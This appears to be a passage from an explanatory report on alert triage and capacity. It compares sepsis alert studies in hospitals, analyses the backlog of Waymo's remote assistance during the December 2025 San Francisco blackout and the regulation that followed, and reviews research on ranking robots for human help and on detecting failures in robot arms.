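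Even the adjusted fall in deaths is large for the number of extra calls. There were 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and 12.2 more patients per 100 received a call. If the extra calls accounted for the whole benefit, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life. Some patients who would have received a call anyway may have benefited from getting it earlier. The researchers also credit staff education and greater awareness, which could have helped patients whether or not the team came.

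Deaths in hospital may also fall because a team that sees dying patients sooner arranges for more of them to go home or to a hospice, where they still die. Kaiser's figures are less affected by this problem because they include deaths after discharge. Before adjustment, Kaiser's death rates in hospital and within 30 days of reaching the threshold both fell by 4.6 percentage points.

HIT Consultant argues that most such projects stall because they rely on passive notifications that busy staff miss. But clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, which were only icons in a list. RWJBarnabas chose a team whose job is to respond, and that may matter more than how the alert arrives. Direct paging also needs limits. Duke's deterioration system recalculates risk every 20 minutes and pages staff automatically, then suppresses further pages about the same patient for six hours, according to DIHI, the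 university's health innovation institute.

### Four English hospital trusts

Comparing death rates before and after a new alert can mislead if the rates were already rising or falling. Honeyford and colleagues tried to account for this using 2010 to 2020 records of about 718,000 patients at four NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. Three trusts introduced a sepsis screening tool. The fourth introduced only a new electronic records system and served as a comparison.

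The researchers used an interrupted time series. They fitted a trend to the death rate before the change, extended it forward to estimate what would have happened without the change, and compared that estimate with the actual death rate. To keep milder cases from entering the count, they followed everyone with a bacterial infection serious enough to need admission, whether or not sepsis was diagnosed. The final figures also adjust for age, other illnesses and time of admission.

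| Trust | What it introduced | Adjusted odds of death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool | 0.93 (0.82–1.05) |
| B | Digital alert, adapted locally | 0.96 (0.88–1.05) |
| C | Digital alert supplied with its records system | 0.83 (0.75–0.91) |
| D | Electronic records, with no sepsis tool | 1.27 (1.01–1.61) |

Before these adjustments, deaths had fallen at every trust with a tool, so each could have claimed success. After adjustment, only trust C had a clear overall reduction. At trusts A and B, the tools were associated with fewer deaths among older patients but not younger ones.

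Trust C's alert was the only one of the three tools to use a wide set of blood tests, which may have made it more useful. But the trust's death rate had been rising before the alert, and the method assumes it would have kept rising. If the rise was about to level off, the estimate overstates the alert's effect. A comparison group of patients with stomach bleeding, whom a sepsis tool shouldn't affect, had no significant fall in deaths, which is evidence against a general improvement in care as the explanation.

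The strongest reason for caution comes from Trust D, where the odds of death rose by 27% when it introduced electronic records, a bigger change than any of the screening tools produced. Honeyford and colleagues doubt that the records system harmed patients on that scale. They think the most likely cause is a change in how staff coded and recorded illness, partly because national rules for coding sepsis changed in 2017 and 2018. Hospitals often install an alert and new software together, so a recording change that lowered the measured odds of death could be mistaken for lives saved by the alert.

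*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert (interval 9% to 29%), close to the figures from TREWS, COMPOSER and Kaiser. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker support than 18 independent confirmations because any studies that compare one period with another share the same bias. Adding more of them narrows the interval without removing that bias.

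## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless cars sent more requests for help than the company's remote staff could answer promptly. Some cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections while they waited. As in the sepsis alert surge of April 2020, a single cause raised the demand for attention across a whole population at once.

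### Who answers a Waymo car

Waymo's remote agents don't watch the cars continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice. According to Waymo, about 70 agents were on duty in February 2026, supporting more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride, so the service depends on most rides needing little or no help.

About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The US group includes a response team that handles collisions, deals with police and firefighters, and arranges towing. Waymo counts this team in its figure of 70, so fewer than 70 people are free for routine questions. Emergency services can also phone a separate hotline.

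### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Waymo (2026) submitted one. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

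| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because of power cuts at its own facilities; city dispatchers start phoning its hotline |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
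| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo about that car |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car blocking the fire crew |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars peak |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, unless the software first asks an agent for confirmation. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

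Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. But the car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, and dispatchers were calling the hotline two hours before it, so the backlog can't explain those early problems.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes, so the average call length would have hidden the worst failure. The dispatchers were also taking about 40% more emergency calls than on a normal day, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

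Mayor Daniel Lurie had a faster way to reach Waymo than the hotline. During the blackout, he texted the company's chief executive the locations of stuck cars, sending five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. SFMTA describes an earlier failure on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline and Waymo acted only after the mayor texted. Waymo therefore had six months' notice that its hotline could fail in an emergency.

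SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout using its records. It also thinks the count is too low, because staff put their normal duties ahead of writing reports.

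### Stalled cars or stalled events

Waymo first declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports. Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The commission defines these stops as lasting at least two minutes, with the car unable to proceed without outside help.

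Several accounts counted each of those stops as a separate car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. But only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any point in those 11 hours, and a spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that some cars had stopped more than once.

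Counting stops instead of cars changes the result, just as counting sepsis alerts per score instead of per hospital stay does. The number of stops is a better measure of the load on remote staff, while the number of cars measures how much of the fleet had trouble. Neither measures how much road the cars blocked or for how long. A two-minute wait on a quiet street and an hour in a busy intersection each count as one stop.

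The total also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in heavy traffic. Waymo adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure the car needed help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Staff had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. SFCTA reports at least 63, and Waymo's percentage implies no more than 63. KQED reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders, which would make 64 if the groups don't overlap. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to retrieve a car, while SFMTA found at least four.

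### What happens when requests outrun staff

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests arrived or how long agents took to answer them, so the numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 70 agents. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents clear 140 a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after 20 minutes 1,200 requests are waiting. A car that joins the queue then and waits its turn gets to an agent after:

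1,200 ÷ 140 = about 8.6 minutes

The delays last longer than the surge. If requests drop to 100 a minute after the surge, agents reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and need another half hour to clear it. This may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars returning to their depots also had to cross dark signals and get through traffic jams.

Now suppose that 20 of the 200 requests each minute are urgent and that a score identifies them without error. Agents answer those first and then have time for 120 of the other 180. The table compares this ranking with two ways of ending the shortage.

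| | Served in turn | Urgent requests first | 100 agents | 60 fewer requests a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a minute | 200 | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| Answers a minute | 140 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| Waiting after 20 minutes | 1,200 | 1,200 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Wait for a new urgent request | 8.6 minutes | under a minute | little or none | little or none |
| Wait for any other new request | 8.6 minutes | 10 minutes | little or none | little or none |

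Ranking requests by urgency could have made a great difference to the ambulance, but it only changes which cars wait, so just as many would have stood in the road. Only more staff, faster answers or fewer requests reduce the number waiting.

### Many requests from one cause

Ordinary days would give this company little warning. If each of its 3,000 cars asks for help once every 30 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons, the company receives about 100 requests a minute. Unrelated requests partly even out, so the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical minute is from the average, is √100, or 10. More than 140 requests in a minute would be over four standard deviations above the average and would almost never happen. A manager looking at months of such data could reasonably conclude that 70 agents were plenty.

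Then the power fails where 800 of the cars are driving, and each of them now sends a request every eight minutes because of a dark traffic signal. That adds 100 requests a minute and doubles the total. These added requests share a cause, so the variation on ordinary days can't predict the size of the surge.

This fleet's backlog wouldn't reach 1,200, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If every request holds a car in place and agents answer in turn, the wait levels off at a little over four minutes. By then, about 320 of the 800 cars in the blackout are standing still at any moment, as are about 270 cars elsewhere that rely on the same agents. The queue stops growing only because so many cars have stopped driving, and a manager who watched only its length could mistake that for recovery.

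In a surge like this one, a car's threshold for requesting confirmation should rise when staff are scarce, as with hospital alerts, because each request then delays other cars and leaves the car that sent it blocking a road. To adjust its threshold, a car needs the length of the queue as well as its own view of the intersection. Waymo says it introduced the requests out of caution in its early deployment and is now adjusting them to its current scale.

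### When one car blocks another

Even accurate scores could rank the cars in the wrong order. Suppose three Waymo cars are waiting in one lane at a dark traffic light, and the software gives each car one point per minute of waiting and five points for carrying a passenger.

| Car | Minutes waiting | Passenger | Score | Can it move if an agent answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the front | 6 | No | 6 | Yes |
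| B, behind A | 5 | Yes | 10 | No, A is in the way |
| C, behind B | 4 | Yes | 9 | No, A and B are in the way |

Agents answer B first and then C, but neither car can move because A is blocking them. Both may have to send another request, which adds to the queue. Agents answer A last, even though answering it would free all three cars. One remedy is to add the scores of the cars behind A to its own, for a total of 25.

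If an ambulance is stuck behind C, the right order is still A, B, C, but the whole group should now come before almost everything else in the city. None of the three scores reflects this unless the software has been told that the ambulance is there and that A is blocking it. On 20 December the dispatchers had that kind of information, but they were on hold. A fleet's urgency score therefore must be able to use reports from outside the cars, and the hotline has to keep working when the main queue is full.

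In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that some robotaxis in images of the blackout were blocking others. He argues that clearing such a jam may mean freeing certain cars before others, or several together, which is hard for a company that treats each car as independent. About a quarter of the incidents in SFMTA's count involved more than one driverless car.

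### What the critics think went wrong

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, according to Fortune. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The queue example supports acting early. If the company stopped new requests after 5 minutes instead of 20, 300 would be waiting instead of 1,200. But suspending a ride service doesn't stop requests at once, because the cars still have to go somewhere. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company did not immediately cancel trips because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Waymo also said the power company had been too optimistic about when electricity would return.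 These are fair reasons for hesitating at noon, but weaker ones for the 55 minutes after requests surged, when Waymo could see its response times getting longer.

Soon after the blackout, Smith considered three explanations, which he labelled speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the agents' advice, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He warned that a poor system can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo later described a backlog, which is equally consistent with a poor system and with a well-run one that had too few staff.

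Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks. In its first statement, which LightSource reproduces, Waymo partly blamed the outage's "impact on local connectivity" for the late confirmations. The company's longer account that week and its January filing attribute the delays to the number of requests and do not mention connectivity. If some cars had no connection, neither a better ranking nor more agents could have helped them.

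Those cars would have needed to get out of the way by themselves. Under the industry's standard levels of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as safe. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

City officials were more concerned about who had to deal with the cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the emergency management department, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance". Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day work but not for a disaster. The example of the 3,000 cars shows how the same staff can be adequate for one but not the other.

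### What Waymo changed, and what it declined to disclose

Waymo's most promising fix reduces the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and lets them cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. That one decision can replace hundreds of separate answers. In the queue example, removing 60 of the 100 extra requests a minute would stop the backlog from growing, even with no additional agents.

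Robotaxis that ask for confirmation less often will also miss some answers that matter. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, which should not be treated as four-way stops. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because of problems at manually controlled intersections. There is no evidence that the blackout update caused those problems, but they suggest that some of the confirmations the update removes could be useful.

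Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. This is like a hospital tracking how many of its patients have alerts. The alert would have been most useful around 5 pm. It could not have warned of the car at the substation, and because it is tied to traffic signals, it won't detect a surge in requests with another cause.

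At the March hearing, Waymo said it had trained its hotline staff further, improved its ability to add people during major incidents, and created what SFCTA calls a "triage-type of system" for prioritising operational issues. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Cooper also said the company had made sure a line of communication would always be open during large events.

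The triage system is the change closest to an urgency score and the hardest to assess. Accounts of the hearing don't specify whether it ranks requests from cars, calls from dispatchers, cars that need a tow truck, or all three together, and they don't include its criteria or any test results. If it ranks each group separately, a dispatcher could still be left waiting while agents answer minor questions.

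SFCTA lists several things that Waymo declined to tell the supervisors:

- how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic
- the ratio of remote operators to the whole fleet
- when the company would increase its capacity

Waymo had published its staffing figures two weeks earlier, so the ratio on a typical day was public. Outsiders still can't tell how many agents were working on 20 December, or how many more Waymo could have called in and how quickly. Cooper could not say how many people the company had since added for surges. He also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software. The city had sent two such messages about the 5:32 pm fire, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the crews.

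Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the company can add agents as demand rises. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. Jain replied that their location had made no difference. He was almost certainly right about speed, since a message to an overseas agent takes about a tenth of a second longer, and the cars waited for minutes. The hearing did not settle whether agents who know the city would make better decisions.

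### What Markey's investigation found

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. Without that number, nobody outside a company can estimate how close it is to a backlog. The estimate also requires the time each answer takes and the number of people on duty. For Waymo, only the number of people on duty is public.

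Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use agents overseas. They make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office regards this as a safety risk because road rules differ between countries.

The companies also reported different latencies, the time a message takes to travel between car and agent. One-way averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A delay that short matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for advice than when a person is steering it remotely.

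More seriously, federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, even though every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice. Shorter answers clear a queue faster, so a company under pressure has a reason to hurry its agents. Judging a triage system by waiting times alone would miss the mistakes that hurrying can cause.

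Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and said he was working on legislation. Missy Cummings of George Mason University had already said that the blackout showed the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

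### More jams in 2026

Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Cars that might at first have needed only a short answer or a gap in the traffic needed a tow truck after waiting. An urgency score that ignores battery charge would fail to flag a waiting car that is about to run out.

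Lurie later wrote to the state, citing reports that manual overrides meant for public safety staff "did not work as designed". He asked for working overrides and for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies. Smith told the station that keeping robotaxis off the streets during major events might work temporarily but can't be the permanent answer, because people such as hospital staff still need to travel.

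In November the cause was a storm. Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and created traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped with the fireworks or the flood. A fleet operator can prepare for known causes, but it also needs a plan for surges with unforeseen causes.

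The November recall covered 4,488 robotaxis, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The fleet had grown by about half since February. With 70 agents on duty, that would be one agent for every 64 cars, though Waymo may have added staff since. The recall followed a different kind of failure, in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. California had already banned Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

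### New rules for remote staff

Since 1 July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has required driverless car companies to run a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The longest hold during the blackout was more than 100 times that limit. Later that month, KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported that the federal regulator wanted companies to make changes by the end of July so that their cars would not block first responders. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) described a bill in Congress that would set national standards for the same problem.

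California went further with SB 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. An early version required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, and a later version required one for every five, according to a California Legislature analysis. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 workers under the first ratio and 600 under the second. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio does not account for how often cars request help.

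The queue example partly supports that objection. On an ordinary day, 100 requests a minute at 30 seconds each would keep 50 people busy, so 550 of 600 would have nothing to do. In the blackout, 100 people would be enough. But staffing based only on ordinary requests per hour would leave too few people for the surge. A better rule would require a company to show how many requests it could answer if most of its cars in one city asked for help at once.

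The final law takes a step in that direction. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) contains no ratio, but companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that could run at the same time. How much this helps depends on how the state interprets "maximum". A company with 70 agents can run only 70 sessions at once, so a rule based on sessions rather than waiting cars could leave the shortage in place.

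Other parts of the law apply more directly to the December blackout. Companies must send local technicians immediately when emergency staff ask for them. They must also report response times to the state every quarter, and the state must publish summary statistics. Outsiders could then regularly see, for the first time, how long emergency staff wait for help with a stuck car. A company can also be fined up to $10,000 if its car obstructs first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

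Companies must also tell local emergency services about any fleetwide failure that could create a hazard. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, warned that the draft defined such a failure broadly enough to include an incident affecting only a few cars. Emergency staff could then receive so many minor notices that they had less time for other work. If the threshold were too low, dispatchers would develop the same alert fatigue that nurses have with sepsis alerts.

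## Research systems that rank robots, and how they were tested

Waymo hasn't published the criteria for its triage system, but university researchers have described several ways to rank robots or predict their failures. The earlier systems choose which robot a person should help, and their designers judged them mainly by how much work the fleet got done. Newer detectors predict whether a robot arm will fail at its task, and their designers count misses and false alarms. But robots fail far more often in those tests than a working fleet could tolerate, and the detectors do worse on tasks they weren't trained on.

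### Scaled Autonomy and the operator's choices

One person can monitor four robots but not twelve. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which of four robots an operator chose to control, trained a model on those choices, and used the model to choose which robot the operator would control in a fleet of twelve.

The model gives each robot a score, φ, based on its situation. It assumes that the operator picks robot i with probability:

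P(i) = e^φ(i) ÷ (the sum of e^φ over all the robots)

If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator is expected to pick the first 61% of the time, the second 22% and each of the others 8%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the operator's real choices.

This method allows for the possibility that a robot the operator passed over also needed help, since an operator can control only one robot at a time. Swamy and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier that labelled every robot the operator passed over as not needing help. In a simulated fleet of 12 robots with an artificial operator, the classifier picked the robot the operator would ideally have chosen 32% of the time, compared with 79% for their own method.

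The scores can only rank robots, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. There is no threshold for triggering an alert, so the study did not count true or false alerts.

The study instead measured how well the fleet did. Twelve people each managed 12 simulated robots that had to cross rooms full of hazards in a video game. The robots did significantly better when the software chose which one the person controlled. In a pilot version, the software only highlighted its suggestion, but people found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. In a much smaller test on real hardware, one of the researchers drove laps with up to three small wheeled robots.

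### Fleet-DAgger and return on human effort

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the problem to several people helping many robots that also learn from the help. Each robot gets a priority score, and a free person helps the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free, so the system has a threshold as well as a ranking.

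Their preferred version gives top priority to robots that can't continue without a reset, then to robots that are uncertain what to do, then to robots at risk of getting stuck. But at the start of training it gives stuck robots no priority, because people can improve the shared software faster by demonstrating the task on other robots. The score therefore partly measures how much the fleet can learn from a robot, as if a hospital ranked patients partly by how much its doctors could learn from treating them.

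Hoque and colleagues judged the rankings mainly by return on human effort:

return = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + human time spent helping)

In an invented example, 10 people look after 100 robots. With one ranking, the fleet completes 500 tasks and people spend 20 units of time helping, for a return of 0.1 × 500 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 2.4. With another, it completes 450 tasks with 10 units of help, for a return of about 4.1. The second ranking scores much higher, but that score doesn't show whether the 50 missing tasks were spread evenly across the fleet or came from a few robots that nobody helped all day. The researchers also reported resets and idle time, which would reveal some of this.

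In simulations of 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the preferred version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors were software that could switch between robots instantly, with a perfect understanding of each situation. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the advantage was small. One likely reason is that the robot's software was often uncertain which of several equally good pushes to choose, although any of them would have worked without human help.

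Later projects have dropped some of these assumptions. *Fleet-DAgger* treated all supervisors as interchangeable, but *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) matches each failure to a person according to skill, workload and urgency, since a remote operator, for example, can't pick a cable up off the floor. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses short status messages from driverless vehicles to identify which are likely to need an operator. The *HECTOR* paper (2026), which describes a system for supervising robot fleets, argues that no universal measure reliably predicts whether a robot's plan will remain sound once it starts, so people still have to check.

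### Robot vitals at Birmingham

*Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, from a group at the University of Birmingham, describes a framework inspired by patient triage, in which low-level measurements play the part of pulse and breathing rate. A measurement qualifies as a vital if it consistently accompanies failure, faulty behaviour or malfunction, according to another paper with the same title. The software uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to combine the vitals into one figure for the robot's health.

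The doctoral thesis *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming* (Ramesh, 2025) tested the framework with human operators in scenarios modelled on disaster response and remote inspection. Visual cues about a robot's condition led operators to act more cautiously, which lowered the overall risk of robot failure. One such cue, the subject of *Robot Health Indicator* (2023), was a health bar like those in video games. A later interface for triaging several robots used cues for more than one sense. It improved task performance and reduced the risk of failure without adding to operators' mental workload.

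Like the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts, these experiments tested a score together with its display and the people responding to it. They are therefore better evidence that such a system can help than that the score is accurate. Operators' personality, trust and understanding of the system affected the results, so the same score might work less well with different staff.

A health figure also isn't enough to decide which robot to help first. Ramesh points out that robots needing help at the same time can differ greatly in how much they matter to the mission. A slightly degraded robot on a critical task may need help before a badly degraded one with nothing important to do.

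### One stuck robot, several requests

*Scaled Autonomy* and *Fleet-DAgger* treat robots as independent. In *Single Operator, Multiple Robots*, Kaminka and Elmaliach studied teams whose robots depend on one another, such as robots moving in formation. When one robot gets stuck, the others can't continue, and several soon call for help. If the operator answers the calls one at a time, the rest of the team stands idle.

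In their solution, the waiting robots that still work use the formation to estimate where the missing robot should be and help the operator find it. In experiments with 25 operators, this shortened the search for a dead robot compared with existing methods and made the results more consistent across operators.

Waymo's lines of blocked cars posed a similar problem during the blackout. Combining the requests from each line into one would shorten the queue and help staff find the cause.

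*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that learn when not to join the queue for an operator. They weigh the wait against the consequences of trying alone and failing. This is a learned version of raising the alert threshold when staff are scarce.

### Predicting that a robot arm will fail

Since 2025, much of the research has turned to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed at 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones. The paper introduced a detector that computes a failure score from the VLA's internal signals as the robot works.

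*SAFE* reports an average AUROC of 0.78 in simulation on tasks the detector had never seen, compared with 0.81 on familiar ones. The best rival method reached 0.74 on the unseen tasks. But the calculation used the highest score from the entire run, even if it came after the robot had dropped the object. Counting every score up to discharge made the first Epic sepsis model look better in the same way.

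Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted an alarm as a success only if it came no later than the failure. They compared their detector, VLA-TuG, with their versions of several others, including the detector from *ActProbe* (2026), which looks for signs of failure in the robot's planned movements, and the one from *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026). The figures below give the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Guessing would score about 20% at best.

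| Detector | Simulator, familiar tasks | Simulator, new tasks | Simulator, new skills | Real arm, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 68 | 40 | 39 | 26 |
| SAFE (LSTM version) | 65 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| FailureSpot | 26 | 20 | 20 | – |
| ActProbe | 13 | 23 | 14 | – |

VLA-TuG's clearest advantage was on new skills, such as pushing a button when no training task had involved a button. Only two detectors had results for a real robot arm doing a new task, and neither was much better than guessing.

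A single threshold gives figures closer to those in the hospital studies. With a target of at most 20% false alarms, VLA-TuG caught 58% of failures in time on familiar simulated tasks and raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs. On new tasks, it caught 37% and raised false alarms on 16%. Its PPV on new tasks was still 81%, far above that of any sepsis model described so far.

Most of that difference comes from the base rate of failure, which was 58% in this simulator. The next table applies the new-task rates to 1,000 runs, first at that failure rate and then at an invented rate of 1%, which would be more realistic for a deployed robot.

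| | 58% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 580 | 10 |
| Failures caught in time | about 215 | about 4 |
| False alarms | about 65 | about 153 |
| False alarms per failure caught in time | 0.3 | about 40 |

The calculation assumes that the detector separates good runs from bad ones equally well at both rates, which nobody has tested. Other tests also used high failure rates. For its real-robot experiments, *SAFE* deliberately collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, a failure rate of 50%.

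Robot failures allow much shorter lead times than emergencies in hospitals. On the real arm in the study by Podolinsky and colleagues, 57% of failures were bad grasps, which happened an average of 4.7 seconds into the run. Even an alarm at the start of the run would have given a remote operator less than five seconds on average. A failure detector can pause the robot so that a person can respond later, but every false alarm then leaves a working robot idle until someone responds. In a few demonstrations, the researchers paused the robot, nudged it towards the right place and let it continue, and it succeeded, but they did not measure how often this works.

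### How researchers set the alarm threshold

Most of these detectors use conformal prediction, the family of methods that COMPOSER uses to decide which patients not to score. In a simple version, the researchers record the highest failure score from each of 19 successful runs. To allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, they set the threshold at the second-highest of those 19 scores. When a new successful run's highest score is ranked with the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first or second, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%.

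The method needs no failed runs, so it can't estimate how many failures the detector will miss. It also doesn't weigh the consequences of a missed failure against those of a false alarm, as the formula for hospital thresholds does, so someone has to choose the 10%.

*SAFE* varies the threshold during a run, setting it higher at moments when successful runs normally score higher. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps it constant because some tasks take much longer on one attempt than on another, so the same moment can fall at different stages of the task in different runs. Task times would also vary this way for most robots outside a laboratory.

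The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that this is only approximately true for new tasks but found that scores on successful runs stayed stable, which suggests that thresholds transfer well. Podolinsky and colleagues, however, found that false alarms were more common on new tasks. With a target rate of 20%, the method from *SAFE* gave false alarms on 18% of successful runs on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones, while a simpler method with a constant threshold gave them on 19% and 37%.

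Their alternative tests each possible threshold against two targets, one for false alarms and one for failures caught in time, and gives no threshold if none meets both. With targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, it found a threshold in 7 of 14 trials. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 5 of those 7, compared with 3 of 14 for each of the other methods. This comparison favours the new method because it excludes the 7 trials where the method found no threshold, which may have been the hardest. Still, a company would be better off learning before deployment that a detector can't meet its targets.

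Researchers can also reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. Suppose each detector catches 80% of failures, gives false alarms on 10% of successful runs, and makes its mistakes independently of the other. Requiring agreement cuts false alarms to 1% but catches only 64% of failures. Accepting an alarm from either detector catches 96% but raises false alarms to 19%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) required agreement between a score for unfamiliar camera images and a score for uncertain actions, and still predicted 91% of failures, probably because failing robots tended to show both signs. The paper suggests accepting either signal where a failure could hurt someone. *VLA-FAIL* accepts either signal by default, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns can add false alarms.

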